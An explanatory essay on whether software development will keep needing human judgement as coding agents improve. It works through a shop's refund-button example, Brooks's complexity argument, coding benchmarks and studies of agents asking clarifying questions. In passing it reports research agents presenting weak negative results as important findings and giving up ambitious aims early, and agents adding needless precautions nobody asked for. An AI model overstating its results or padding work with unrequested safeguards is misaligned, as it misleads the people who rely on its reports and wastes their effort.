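# Whether software development will still need human judgement as AI models improve

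## What does building software involve besides writing code?

Software development is the work of planning, building, testing and maintaining computer programs. Writing code, the instructions that a computer executes, is one part of that work. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (Alenezi, 2026) cites the textbook writer Ian Sommerville's classic definition of software engineering, which also includes requirements, design, validation and later change. Outsiders had little reason to care about the distinction when the same people did all of this work, but coding agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. These agents are AI systems that read a codebase, edit files, run commands and tests, and carry a programming task through many steps. Whether software development will still need human judgement depends on the rest of the work.

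### A refund button, from request to upkeep

Suppose the customer-service manager at an online kitchenware shop wants a refund button on the order page, because two staff spend their mornings answering refund emails. Mastykarz (2026), in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, uses a similarly small request, "add a button", to show how many questions a mature organisation has to answer before anyone writes code.

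The first conversation is about the shop, and code hardly comes up. It covers whether customers can press the button or only staff, how long after delivery they can press it, whether the refund includes postage, and how much money goes back if someone bought three pans on a three-for-two offer and returns one. The answers are *requirements*, the things that the people who will use or pay for a system need it to do, whether or not anyone has written them down. For example, staff quietly accept late returns from regular customers and refuse them from people who send back everything they buy, but the manager may not think to mention this. This is *tacit knowledge*, which people have from experience but have not written down. The conversation should produce a *specification*, a statement of how the software must behave that is precise enough to build from and check against.

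The button also has to work with the systems the shop already runs. An outside company handles the payments, a warehouse program counts the stock, and a twenty-year-old package keeps the accounts. The accounting package accepts refunds only as negative invoices, in a file it reads once a night. It is a *legacy system*, which means old software that an organisation still depends on, often poorly documented and connected to many other systems. If the button returns the customer's money but the invoice never reaches the accounts, the shop's tax return will be wrong. Mastykarz's questions include which service owns the function, why nobody built it before and which team owns the area.

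This button also sends money out of the business, so somebody has to think about how people could abuse it. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit. Here it might let a customer change the order number in the web address and collect a refund on a stranger's order. A developer or an agent can look for that in the code. The shop also needs a *threat model*, an account of what it must protect, from whom, and which risks it accepts. For example, reading the code can't settle whether the shop should pay a refund before the pan comes back, which will lose it some money to fraud, or wait for the pan, which will lose it some customers.

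A developer then writes the code, which includes the visible button, a function on the server that checks the order and contacts the payment company, a record for the accounts, and some tests. The developer submits the work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it into the codebase. The shop then publishes a *release*, a packaged version of the program for users, and may switch the button on for a few customers first. After that, the code needs maintenance indefinitely, for example when the payment company changes its interface, a new consumer law lengthens the return period, or somebody discovers that two quick clicks produce two refunds.

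In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) sort the work into three layers. *Decide* covers framing the problem, specifying and planning. *Execute* covers design and implementation. *Deliver* covers testing, verification, integration, maintenance and being accountable for the result. They argue that deciding and delivering resist automation, and stress that the layers are not sequential phases. For example, a developer halfway through the refund code may find that an order paid by gift card has no bank card to refund, and go back to the manager to ask what to do. Business understanding matters most in deciding, while security and integration come up in every layer. For refunds, the shop decides which fraud to tolerate, the code checks who is asking, and after release somebody watches the payouts and reconciles the accounts.

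### How much of the job is coding?

The most often quoted figures come from *Today was a Good Day*, a 2019 study of Microsoft developers by Meyer, Barr and colleagues. The researchers gathered 5,971 responses, over four months according to a summary by DX, about how developers had spent their time at work and what had made the day good or typical. They sorted the days into six types: coding, testing, bug fixing, meetings, collaboration and a bit of everything. Thomas Zimmermann, one of the four researchers, told a Microsoft Research (2019) podcast that a typical engineer spent about half the day on development of any kind. Writing code took 96 minutes of a good day and 66 minutes of a bad one.

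The same paper reports that earlier studies put coding at 9% to 61% of developers' time. Much of the spread comes from what researchers count as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares several surveys and reports 11% to 16% where "coding" means active coding only, and more than 60% where it also includes related work such as debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). In *Time Warp*, a newer Microsoft survey, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 developers about sixteen activities. The survey listed coding new features, debugging, refactoring and writing tests separately, which helps explain its low figure for coding. Coding took about 11% of the week, meetings and communication 12%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. These numbers are rough, because only 8% of the developers invited answered, all at one company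 and during a security drive.

The definition of coding makes a large difference to how much automation can deliver. If coding takes a share *s* of working time, and agents cut that share to nothing while everything else stays the same, the same people can do 1/(1 − *s*) times as much work. That is about 1.1 times as much if *s* is 9%, and about 2.6 times if *s* is 61%. These figures are not forecasts, because agents also debug, write tests and draft documents, and most of the data predates capable agents. The remaining time also includes useful work. Meyer and colleagues found that developers resent meetings while they are building, but that meetings are common and constructive during planning, specification and release. The shop's staff would settle the three-for-two question in some of those meetings.

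### Essential and accidental complexity

Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, based a famous argument on the same arithmetic in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He borrowed two terms from Aristotle. Software's *essential* difficulties are the inherent ones of working out exactly what it must do in every case and how its parts fit together. Its *accidental* difficulties come from expressing that with the tools of the day. The three-for-two rule is an essential difficulty, since it is awkward to state even in plain English. Remembering how the payment company requires messages to be formatted is an accidental one.

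Brooks modelled the time a task takes by multiplying each component's frequency by the time it needs, then adding the results. Eliminating one component saves only the time spent on it. Eliminating accidental work therefore cannot make developers ten times as productive unless it makes up more than nine-tenths of all effort. Brooks thought the accidental share was already well below that because earlier inventions had reduced it. The most important of these, high-level programming languages, let people write programs in terms closer to their own concepts than to the machine's operations, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

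Brooks argued that the remaining work was hard for reasons no notation could remove. Two of his four reasons were that software is complex and that it cannot be drawn the way a building can. The other two apply directly to the refund button. Software must conform to "the many human institutions and systems" around it, whose rules are often arbitrary, as with the nightly file of negative invoices. Successful software also always has to change, because its users, the law and the machines around it change. Worst of all, in Brooks's view, the client usually does not know what to ask for. He held that nobody can specify a modern program completely and correctly before building and trying some versions of it, so he recommended quick prototypes. He also expected little from artificial intelligence, because he thought the hard part was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

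Brooks's argument holds for any tool that only speeds up expression. It does not rule out tools that help with the essence, and Brooks spent the last part of the essay on ways to attack the essence, including prototyping. It is also somewhat unclear where the line between essence and expression falls in 2026. Brooks counted design as essential work, but Narayanan and Kapoor put it in the execute layer, which they say AI has already compressed. If they are right about the compression, agents already do some of the work that Brooks thought safe. But *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at the AI company Anthropic, in which respondents reported their largest productivity gains in implementation and debugging and their smallest in design and planning.

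### What coding agents can do, and how people measure it

For two years the standard test of coding agents was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each problem began as an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature, which a human developer had already resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then check that the change works and breaks nothing else. Hamblin and colleagues report that the best score rose from 4.4% in the benchmark's early days to 79.2% by December 2025. On 1 September 2026 the best score in Vals AI's table, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), was 97%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which took under ten minutes and cost $1.29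 per problem on average. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores can hardly rise further.

There are reasons to discount the 97% score somewhat. Of the 500 tasks, 455 are classed as taking a person less than an hour, and only three as taking more than four hours. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, after engineers audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found 59.4% of them faulty. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned. About 82 tasks are therefore nearly unsolvable, and an agent that solved only the others would score around 84%. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of the problems or their published solutions from its training data, so a score of 97% probably reflects some memorization as well as skill.

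METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that depends less on a single set of puzzles. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks and runs the model on the same ones. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent runs. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the abilities of public models are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's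 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Estimates of long horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, pointed out that when Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours early in the year, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were that long, and METR had often estimated the human times for those instead of measuring them. The type of task also matters. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with what OpenAI and Google record on their own staff's work, and found the estimates 33 and 41 times too long at a stricter success rate of 80%. Those estimates are extrapolations,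 not METR's own measurements, but a gap of that size is hard to explain by method alone.

Companies also report the share of their code that AI writes. At the leading AI companies it is most of the code, and the social-media company Snap reported 65% of new code in April 2026. The share measures only output, so it doesn't show who chose the feature, who checked it or how long that took. Narayanan and Kapoor call it almost completely disconnected from whether firms still need developers.

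Coding benchmarks mostly leave out the work of deciding what the software should do, which in the refund example meant working out the rules. Human reviewers created SWE-bench Verified by selecting good problems from an earlier set, and the SWE-bench project lists a clear problem description among the things they checked for, so vagueness counted as a defect. Hamblin and colleagues looked at the 26 coding benchmarks that developers of 39 leading models used between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of them, the agent receives a specification that it can assume is correct and complete. Their own benchmark, on the design of specifications, is an attempt to fill this gap. A high score is good evidence that an agent could build the refund button once somebody had worked out the rules, but weak evidence that it could work out the rules itself.

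*Vibe coding* means telling an agent what to build and accepting the result without reading the code. *Agentic engineering* means building software through agents while a skilled person directs the work, checks it and takes responsibility for it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two as ends of a spectrum, with no sharp line between them. The shop's manager might reasonably vibe-code a page that adds up last month's refunds for a staff meeting, but not the button that pays the refunds. Engineers who work with agents spend much of their effort understanding code. In SWE-chat, a dataset of agent sessions that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, open-source developers asked for help understanding existing code more often than they asked for new code (19% against 13%). These developers had all volunteered their logs, so others may behave differently.

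### Ability, access and authority

People may give any of three reasons for claiming that a piece of software work needs a human, and better models affect each reason differently.

A *limit of ability* is a case where the model cannot do the task well even with all the relevant information. Suppose the agent has the shop's code, its discount rules and its complete refund policy, but still writes a function that lets a customer return one pan from a three-for-two offer and keep the whole discount. The error comes from the model's reasoning, so a better model might avoid it.

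A model faces a *limit of access* when it lacks information that people have, often unwritten. For example, the shop's owner once agreed by phone to issue a restaurant chain's refunds only as account credit, never to a card. An agent with no record of the call will send the money to the card, however capable it is. To prevent this, someone has to tell the agent about the agreement, or the agent has to ask the right person the right question.

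A *limit of authority* exists where law, contract or choice requires a person to decide or to answer for the result. An agent may estimate quite accurately how much the shop will lose to fraud if it pays refunds under £50 without waiting for the goods, but the owner bears that loss and may want to set the limit personally. The shop's contract with the payment company may also require a named employee to approve any change to how money leaves the business. A more intelligent agent would still be bound by that requirement unless the parties agreed to drop it.

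A rough way to tell the first two limits apart is to give the model everything the people involved know and see whether it still fails. The limit is one of authority when the model's answer is right but a person still has to approve it. These limits overlap, and a task can move from one to another. For example, the shop's leniency towards regular customers is a limit of access until the manager mentions it. It then becomes a limit of authority, because the shop has to decide whether to write that favouritism into its software, where other customers may notice it.

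## Why might better models leave human judgement necessary, and why might they not?

Limits on what models can do weaken as the models improve, and recent benchmark scores show how quickly that can happen. People who expect software work to keep needing human judgement therefore have to explain why some limit will remain. They mostly give four reasons. First, part of the difficulty of software comes from the problem itself, and no tool can remove it. Second, human decisions move to a higher level whenever AI takes over a lower one. Third, agents lack the context that employees pick up on the job. Fourth, training works poorly where no program can check the answer. Writers often combine these reasons, but each involves a different limit and would take a different kind of progress to overcome.

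### Essential complexity

Developers who doubt that AI will transform their work still rely on Brooks's argument from 1986. Bennett (2026), in *Let's talk about LLMs*, applies it to language models, assuming that essential and accidental difficulty are distinct and that accidental difficulty is less than nine-tenths of the total. Bennett goes further than Brooks and doubts that removing all accidental difficulty would even double output in mature fields. Bennett builds database-backed web applications, a field where tools could already generate a program's skeleton twenty years ago, and spends most of the time finding out what people want, drafting specifications and testing prototypes. *The Specification Paradox* (2026), a paper on requirements, likewise argues that generative AI reduces implementation work but that essential complexity "remains rooted in the problem itself".

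One reply is that nobody can know the accidental share in advance. Luu (2020), in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, points out that Brooks judged one class of tools after another to be nearly exhausted, shortly before each improved greatly. For example, when Microsoft was building Windows 2000, a decade after Brooks wrote, a team of 5,000 could merge only about 100 changes on a good day because its tools for combining people's work were so poor. Luu thinks better tools, practices and hardware could easily have made that work ten times faster. Luu also claims never to have worked on a serious problem that accidental complexity didn't dominate. The essay also guessed, correctly, that a greatly improved version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, might make programmers significantly more productive.

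Luu and Bennett, both experienced programmers describing their own work, disagree greatly about how much of it is accidental. This is partly because their jobs differ. Luu's examples are searching logs and querying performance data, where the question is clear and the tools are awkward, while Bennett has clients to interview. But the disagreement also suggests that the accidental share is too poorly defined to support a forecast.

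The more important reply is that Brooks's limit applies only to tools that leave the essential work alone, which would be true even if Bennett were right about the share. Earlier tools left that work alone because they expressed decisions people had already made. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, can translate the kitchenware shop's refund rule but can't suggest one. A coding agent can suggest a rule, detect that it conflicts with the three-for-two offer, and draft an alternative. Suppose half of all effort is essential. Eliminating the other half can only double output. If a tool also does four-fifths of the essential half, people are left with a tenth of the original work and can produce ten times as much.

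Brooks considered something like this under the name "automatic programming", meaning generating a program from a statement of the problem. He cited the computer scientist David Parnas, who thought the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language, because somebody usually had to specify the method of solution too. Brooks allowed a few exceptions, such as sorting programs, where a handful of parameters described the problem, people already knew many methods for solving it, and explicit rules determined which to use. He found it "hard even to imagine" how the technique could extend to ordinary software. Language models have now extended it, since an agent working from a bug report receives a problem and chooses the method itself. Bennett thinks automatic programming is the closest match in Brooks's essay to today's models and dismisses it with the same quotation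 from Parnas, but that objection is now much weaker.

Brooks's observation about clients has held up better. If clients can't say exactly what they want until they have tried some versions, then part of the specification doesn't exist yet, and a model can't deduce it. Agents make Brooks's remedy much quicker to carry out, since one could build five working refund pages in an afternoon, but somebody at the shop still has to try them and react. The argument from essential complexity is therefore weakening where it depends on models being unable to handle intricate design. When clients have to discover what they want, the limits are access and authority, and a more capable model helps mainly by speeding up the discovery.

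### Do human decisions keep moving up?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will make more and more of the decisions in software development. They nevertheless expect the work of deciding to stay as large as it is now, and their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Once AI can make a certain decision, every competitor can delegate it, so it no longer gives anyone an advantage.
2. Companies therefore direct human effort to the decisions that AI can't yet make, which are at a higher level.
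3. Software keeps growing more complex, so there is always a higher level.
4. Human decision-making therefore moves upward indefinitely and never runs out.

For example, once every online retailer has an agent that writes sensible refund rules, having them won't win the kitchenware shop any customers. Its owner might instead think about whether to repair old pans or rent out expensive mixers, and what software either business would need.

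Software work that involves less judgement has declined before. For more than two decades, US labour statisticians have counted programmers, who mostly carry out other people's designs, separately from software engineers, who also do more of the decision-making and delivery. Narayanan and Kapoor note that programming has been shrinking and pays much less than software engineering. But the tools of that period couldn't make decisions at any level, so this history is weak evidence of what will happen when tools can.

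Suppose a model also makes the higher-level decision better, and predicts more accurately than the owner whether renting out mixers would be profitable. The first step of the argument still holds, and so does the third, since software may well keep growing more complex. The second step fails, because human effort no longer improves the higher-level decision. Even if there is always a higher-level decision to make, people won't necessarily make it better than AI. An owner who overruled the model would lose money competing with shops that followed theirs. The shop might still have an advantage in its suppliers or reputation, but neither is a human decision about software.

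The argument therefore needs an extra premise: that at some level people will always decide better than models, or at least improve on the models' decisions. Without it, upward migration describes a transition, which could be short or long. In *What Remains of Software Engineering*, Paxton (2026) suggests where that transition might end. Paxton divides engineering into execution, judgement (choosing and formulating problems) and taste (determining what is good), and expects agents to handle execution entirely but still need help with judgement and struggle with taste. This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but Paxton also expects AI to produce more and more of the design documents, until in some cases a person who has moved up as far as possible has very little to do beyond stating a high-level goal and accepting the finished product.

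In their second defence, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that limited capability is the reason deciding and delivering have resisted AI, and say that even if the technical barriers disappear, people can choose to remain accountable through norms, law and policy. The denial seems to conflict with the rest of their essay, where they write that AI can take over more kinds of decision as its capabilities improve, and that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship critical code without fully testing and understanding it. Limited capability evidently explains some of the present need for people. Choosing to keep people in charge limits AI's authority, and that limit could remain even if models were no worse than people, as long as companies and governments keep making that choice.

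### Agents as capable newcomers

Goedecke (2026), in *You have to beat the models at something*, starts from the mistakes that good agents still make. Simple logic errors have become rare. Many mistakes now come from *ignorance*. An agent rewrites something that an existing module already does, or makes a change in the wrong system because it doesn't know where the company normally puts that kind of code. Others come from what Goedecke calls *paranoia*. An agent checks a value three times in case it's wrong, though the company sets it once and never changes it, or builds an elaborate system to avoid showing data that is ten milliseconds out of date. At the kitchenware shop, an agent might write a complicated recovery process in case the nightly invoice file fails, though the bookkeeper has always just rerun it in the morning.

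Goedecke compares agents to a clever engineer who has just joined the company and might make the same mistakes. Goedecke argues that good changes to a system depend on familiarity that comes from working on it for a long time, which agents don't build up, so somebody who has it must check their work and be willing to overrule them. Goedecke doubts that a second agent can do this job, even one based on a different model, because it lacks the same familiarity. Reviewing models also tend to find small faults whether or not they matter, so a writing agent and a reviewing agent can together produce thousands of lines of needless precautions.

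Goedecke says this would stop being true if someone makes *continual learning* work, so that a model goes on learning from its job after its release, or if the amount of text a model can take in at once becomes truly massive. Both are engineering goals that AI companies have good reason to pursue. Companies can also give agents more to read, and some development teams already prepare maps of their codebases and records of past design decisions for them.

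These remedies suit some of the errors better than others. The agent that failed to reuse a module had access to it in the codebase but didn't find or recognise it. That is a limit of ability, and better search or a longer memory should help. Automated routines can also tidy up afterwards. Huxiu's *对话Claude Code之父* (2026), a Chinese translation of a talk by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reports that Anthropic runs 20 to 30 such routines a day to delete dead code, add tests and merge duplicated abstractions.

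The errors of paranoia are harder to fix this way. Whether ten milliseconds matter depends on what the data is for and how much risk the business will accept. An agent may find the answer in old messages or meeting notes, but often nobody has needed to write it down. Then the agent has to ask, and it must know enough about what is unusual about the company to recognise that the question is worth asking. Sometimes no answer exists yet, and the owner has to choose how much risk to take.

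There is also some reason to think that more training of the present kind won't produce lasting familiarity. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes an explanation for why AI systems are so good at some things and so poor at others. Some brain functions strongly affect what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so the training signal for them is missing. The paper's list includes episodic memory (memory of particular events), lifelong learning, and social and common-sense reasoning, which a developer uses when working out why a manager has asked for something odd. It adds that existing benchmarks hardly measure these functions, so high scores are weak evidence of them. This explanation is a proposal, and progress on continual learning by some other route would avoid the problem.

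Listing what models cannot do is risky, as Goedecke's own record shows. At the start of 2026, Goedecke's list included making working changes to large codebases, but by August it no longer did. Goedecke now advises engineers against retreating into difficult technical specialities, and suggests looking for tasks at which models haven't improved over time. That is a better guide than what models are currently bad at, although models may fail to improve at a task for several years and then improve quickly once somebody finds the right method.

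### Where no program can check the answer

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from *reinforcement learning*. A model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. This requires many tasks and a cheap, reliable way to score the attempts. Programmers' tests work well for scoring code, but no such test exists for whether the kitchenware shop should have a refund button. The shop's figures may give some indication after several months, but by then Christmas, a price rise and a competitor's sale will have affected them too.

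The same problem arises in other kinds of work, such as choosing a new research direction, an example Newsroom America gives in summarising a report by MIT Technology Review. Goedecke uses the argument to explain why models have improved at coding while, in Goedecke's opinion, getting worse at writing. Paxton thinks that most of the problems people need to solve are not well-posed. None of this shows that models will remain poor judges of products unless the skills they gain on checkable tasks also carry over badly to other tasks. Most of the disagreement is about how well those skills carry over, which experiments can test.

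Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that progress on verifiable tasks carries over poorly to open-ended ones. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two, but they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. These claims are compatible because the gap can grow while models improve at both kinds of task, so long as they improve faster at verifiable ones.

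Their evidence comes from a study that all three worked on, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Two agents each worked on the central question of a different unpublished machine learning paper. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits and full web access. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

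The agents understood the questions and proposed research directions much like those the original researchers had chosen. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings. As the study instructed, they sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance through dozens of rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

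The agents had criticism that largely agreed with the experts', but they still couldn't work out how to act on it. That is a problem for anyone who wants to hand over a whole project today. The agreement is mildly encouraging for training models on open-ended work, because AI reviewers that agree with experts could supply part of the missing score. The study is small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. It mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models, although a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Research is also an unusually demanding test, because it has to be original, while a software feature such as a refund button does not.

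METR's tests of judgement had similar results. According to Newsroom America, models failed to design a useful evaluation and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But agents can complete some long practical jobs that no simple benchmark covers. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but a person had to intervene once because it forgot where certain credentials were. The researchers considered that intervention avoidable. They didn't test whether anybody wanted the app.

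Cost is also part of the reason there is no automatic check. Goedecke thinks an AI company could in principle pick people with good taste to grade writing, but sees practical obstacles. A company with many customers could score product decisions by later sales, complaints or cancellations, which are slow and noisy but real measures. Training on them might produce a model that predicts quite well which features customers will use, but it would not settle what the company should aim for, such as whether the shop should accept lower sales to sell pans that last longer. The argument from verifiability therefore supports a limit on what models can do, probably a temporary one of unknown length, while choosing the aims is a question of who has the authority to decide.

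### Forecasts of fuller automation

*We are all Product Engineers now* (Voss, 2026) forecasts that agents will do nearly all software development within ten years. It assumes that "agents are going to eat the entire software development lifecycle" and that there is no upper bound on how much software people need. Voss says the cost of writing code has already collapsed, and expects agents to take over reviewing and maintaining code soon, followed by putting it into production and scaling it up for more users. Voss considers three tasks "possibly safe". From most to least durable, they are deciding what to build, deciding what counts as good, and making software delightful to use.

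Voss admits that agents are mediocre at most of the work after coding, but assumes this is temporary because nothing structural stands in their way. The evidence includes the rapid rise in scores on bug-fixing benchmarks. The best models now score about 59% on harder versions of these benchmarks, and Voss expects that figure to rise in the same way. The earlier rise is good evidence about fixing bugs but weaker evidence about running a service for millions of users, and Voss has not yet seen people use agents to deal with production bottlenecks.

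Voss's reasons for the three exceptions are weaker still. One is that nobody seems to have tried using an agent to work out what customers want, and that could change as soon as somebody does. On quality, Voss asks, "How would you even know, short of asking a human, what good looks like?" This is a better reason, because it doesn't depend on what models can do. If good software means software that satisfies certain people, those people are the authority on whether it does. But asking people what they think is much less work than designing a product for them, and an agent could do the asking.

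Cherny makes a similar division from inside an AI company. According to LeadDev's *Claude Code creator says developers will become builders. Do they agree?* (2026), he told the newsletter Platformer in the spring that he had not written a line of code for more than six months. He considers coding solved and thinks the remaining work is directing agents, understanding users and deciding what to build. In the later talk, he said that Claude Opus 5 could keep working for days, weeks or even months. Huxiu's summary gives the example of a single prompt that led to an 11-day rewrite of a codebase from one programming language into another. This is impressive execution, but the task was unusually well specified, because the old program showed what the new one had to do.

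Cherny runs a product that benefits from the claim that coding is solved, a claim other developers dispute. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues that mistakes are expensive in most of the software companies pay engineers to build, so somebody must understand that software and answer for it. Ewerlöf also thinks that agents don't yet reliably produce code that works as intended, and that the people most confident in the output are those who don't read it. Even so, Cherny's forecast leaves people with much the same work as Narayanan and Kapoor's does. Cherny and the other two disagree more about how much of the remaining work AI can already do.

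At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but Snap's figure was 65% in April 2026, thirteen months after the prediction. Amodei was right about the direction but too early about the date, at least for companies that don't make AI models. He gave no date for the prediction that matters for human judgement. He said that programmers would still have to set the overall design for a while, but that AI would eventually take over those remaining tasks too.

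Earlier forecasts about jobs have done worse. *tl;dr* (2024), an essay that calls fears for software engineering overrated, collects several of them. They include a 2024 headline saying that Nvidia's chief executive thought coding as a career "might already be dead in the water", and a 2023 prediction that ChatGPT would replace programmers within ten years. The ten years do not end until 2033, but Narayanan and Kapoor reported in June 2026 that US employment of software engineers was still growing, though more slowly than it would have without AI. Sceptics have had to revise their forecasts too, as Brooks's doubts about automatic programming and Goedecke's list from January show. In general, AI began writing the code sooner than people expected, but this has not made developers unnecessary as quickly as they predicted.

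AI companies' most ambitious goal is to automate AI research, which would include deciding what to try next. Kirgis and colleagues cite a June 2026 Anthropic post titled "When AI Builds Itself" and a July announcement from OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. They add that the model's 81-page system card, where OpenAI describes its testing, doesn't mention this contribution. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study in November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

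If AI companies succeed, they will have shown that models can make high-level technical decisions well, which would seriously weaken the argument from verifiability and the extra premise that upward migration needs. Their success would be weaker evidence that models can work out what other businesses want, because AI researchers are often their own customers, write down much of what they know, and can measure many improvements with a score. A model that ran an AI laboratory's experiments very well would still not know about the kitchenware shop's telephone agreement with the restaurant chain unless somebody told it or it asked.

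## Can AI systems work out what a business needs?

To find out about the restaurant chain's telephone agreement, an agent would have to notice that an instruction to "refund the customer" is incomplete, then ask the right question of someone who remembers the call. It would also have to judge whether what a business asks for would solve its problem. Suppose most of the kitchenware shop's refund emails come from people whose parcels are late. A refund button would stop the emails, but the shop would lose the sales. A page showing where each parcel is might stop the emails without that loss.

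Noticing, asking and judging are separate skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Researchers have published several tests of these skills since 2025, but the evidence is still limited. Most tests of noticing and asking use artificial gaps or simulated clients, and the most thorough test of judging concerns open-source infrastructure, not businesses.

### Noticing that a request is incomplete

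In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to shorten all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, mostly by cutting error messages and code snippets. They then randomly gave agents either a full or a shortened issue, told the agents they could ask questions, and recorded whether they asked any within the first three turns. An ideal agent would ask questions about every shortened issue and none of the full ones.

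Claude Sonnet 4 did best, but when the prompt only allowed questions, it asked nothing about 44% of the shortened issues. When the prompt called questions critical to success, that share fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly about only 3% of the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder, which solves ordinary SWE-bench problems about as well, never asked anything under any prompt. A model that codes well evidently may still fail to notice missing information, though a sentence of instruction helped at least one model a lot. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date.

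A newer benchmark showed a similar split. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, made 419 vague tasks by deleting one to three details from programming puzzles, and wrote down the question that would recover each detail. A model could ask one question at a time, for up to six rounds, before writing its code. The main score gives more credit for asking the right questions early. If the model's *i*-th question is right, it earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1), which is 1 for the first question, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The researchers divide the total by the highest total possible in that many turns.

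DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, at 0.30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.12 whether or not it reasoned at length first, and asked only one question for roughly every four tasks. When a task had two gaps, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time. The models were fairly good at asking about units and rounding, but poor at asking how to break ties or what order things should happen in. At the shop, such a model might ask whether amounts are in pounds or pence, but not what to do if a customer and an employee start the same refund at once.

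This score can be too high or too low. A model that asks only one good question gets full marks even when two were needed. The score can be too low because some of the deletions removed nothing essential. One puzzle asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string, and the researchers deleted an example showing that ABC should become ABCBA. A model then wrote code that returns ABCCBA. The remaining text still asked for the *shortest* palindrome, so the model could have avoided the mistake by reading more carefully, without asking anything. The researchers also tested fairly old models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, and gave them no tools.

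Real requests are incomplete in less artificial ways. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, collected 163 bug reports and feature requests from 31 Python and Java projects. After interviewing ten engineers at large technology companies about what requests usually leave out, they used AI to help identify the gaps in each request from the codebase, the discussion and the change that developers eventually merged. The average request had between four and five gaps. For example, one user complained that a program stripped spaces from the ends of values when it imported tab-separated files, but didn't mention that the fix must not change how the same importer handles comma-separated files.

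Zhou and colleagues ran three coding agents with each of six models. The combinations resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best resolved 49.7%. In most combinations, the most common cause of failure was a missed requirement, which accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of runs. The figures for missed requirements may be somewhat high, because the AI judge that sorted the failures assigned each one to the earliest stage at which the run went wrong, and understanding the request is the first stage.

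All three agents were most reliable on the intent and scope of a request, which suggests that misunderstanding what people want was not their main problem. They did worse on technical matters such as the code's conventions and the exact meaning of its data structures. OpenAI's agent, Codex, covered only 42% of the points in each of those two categories. Agents could have found much of this information in the codebase, so they were limited mainly by ability. Some of it may have been impossible to guess, though, because the researchers derived the answers partly from the finished change, and another developer might have made different choices.

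### Asking the right question

The agents in SWE-RPG had nobody to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also ran a version of their test in which the models had to ask questions, and a second model played the user, answering only from the full issue. With this help, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on complete issues, while the older Llama 3.1 reached 54%. The Claude Sonnet models searched the codebase first, then asked about four questions on what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder started asking immediately and asked six. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that a user would be unlikely to know.

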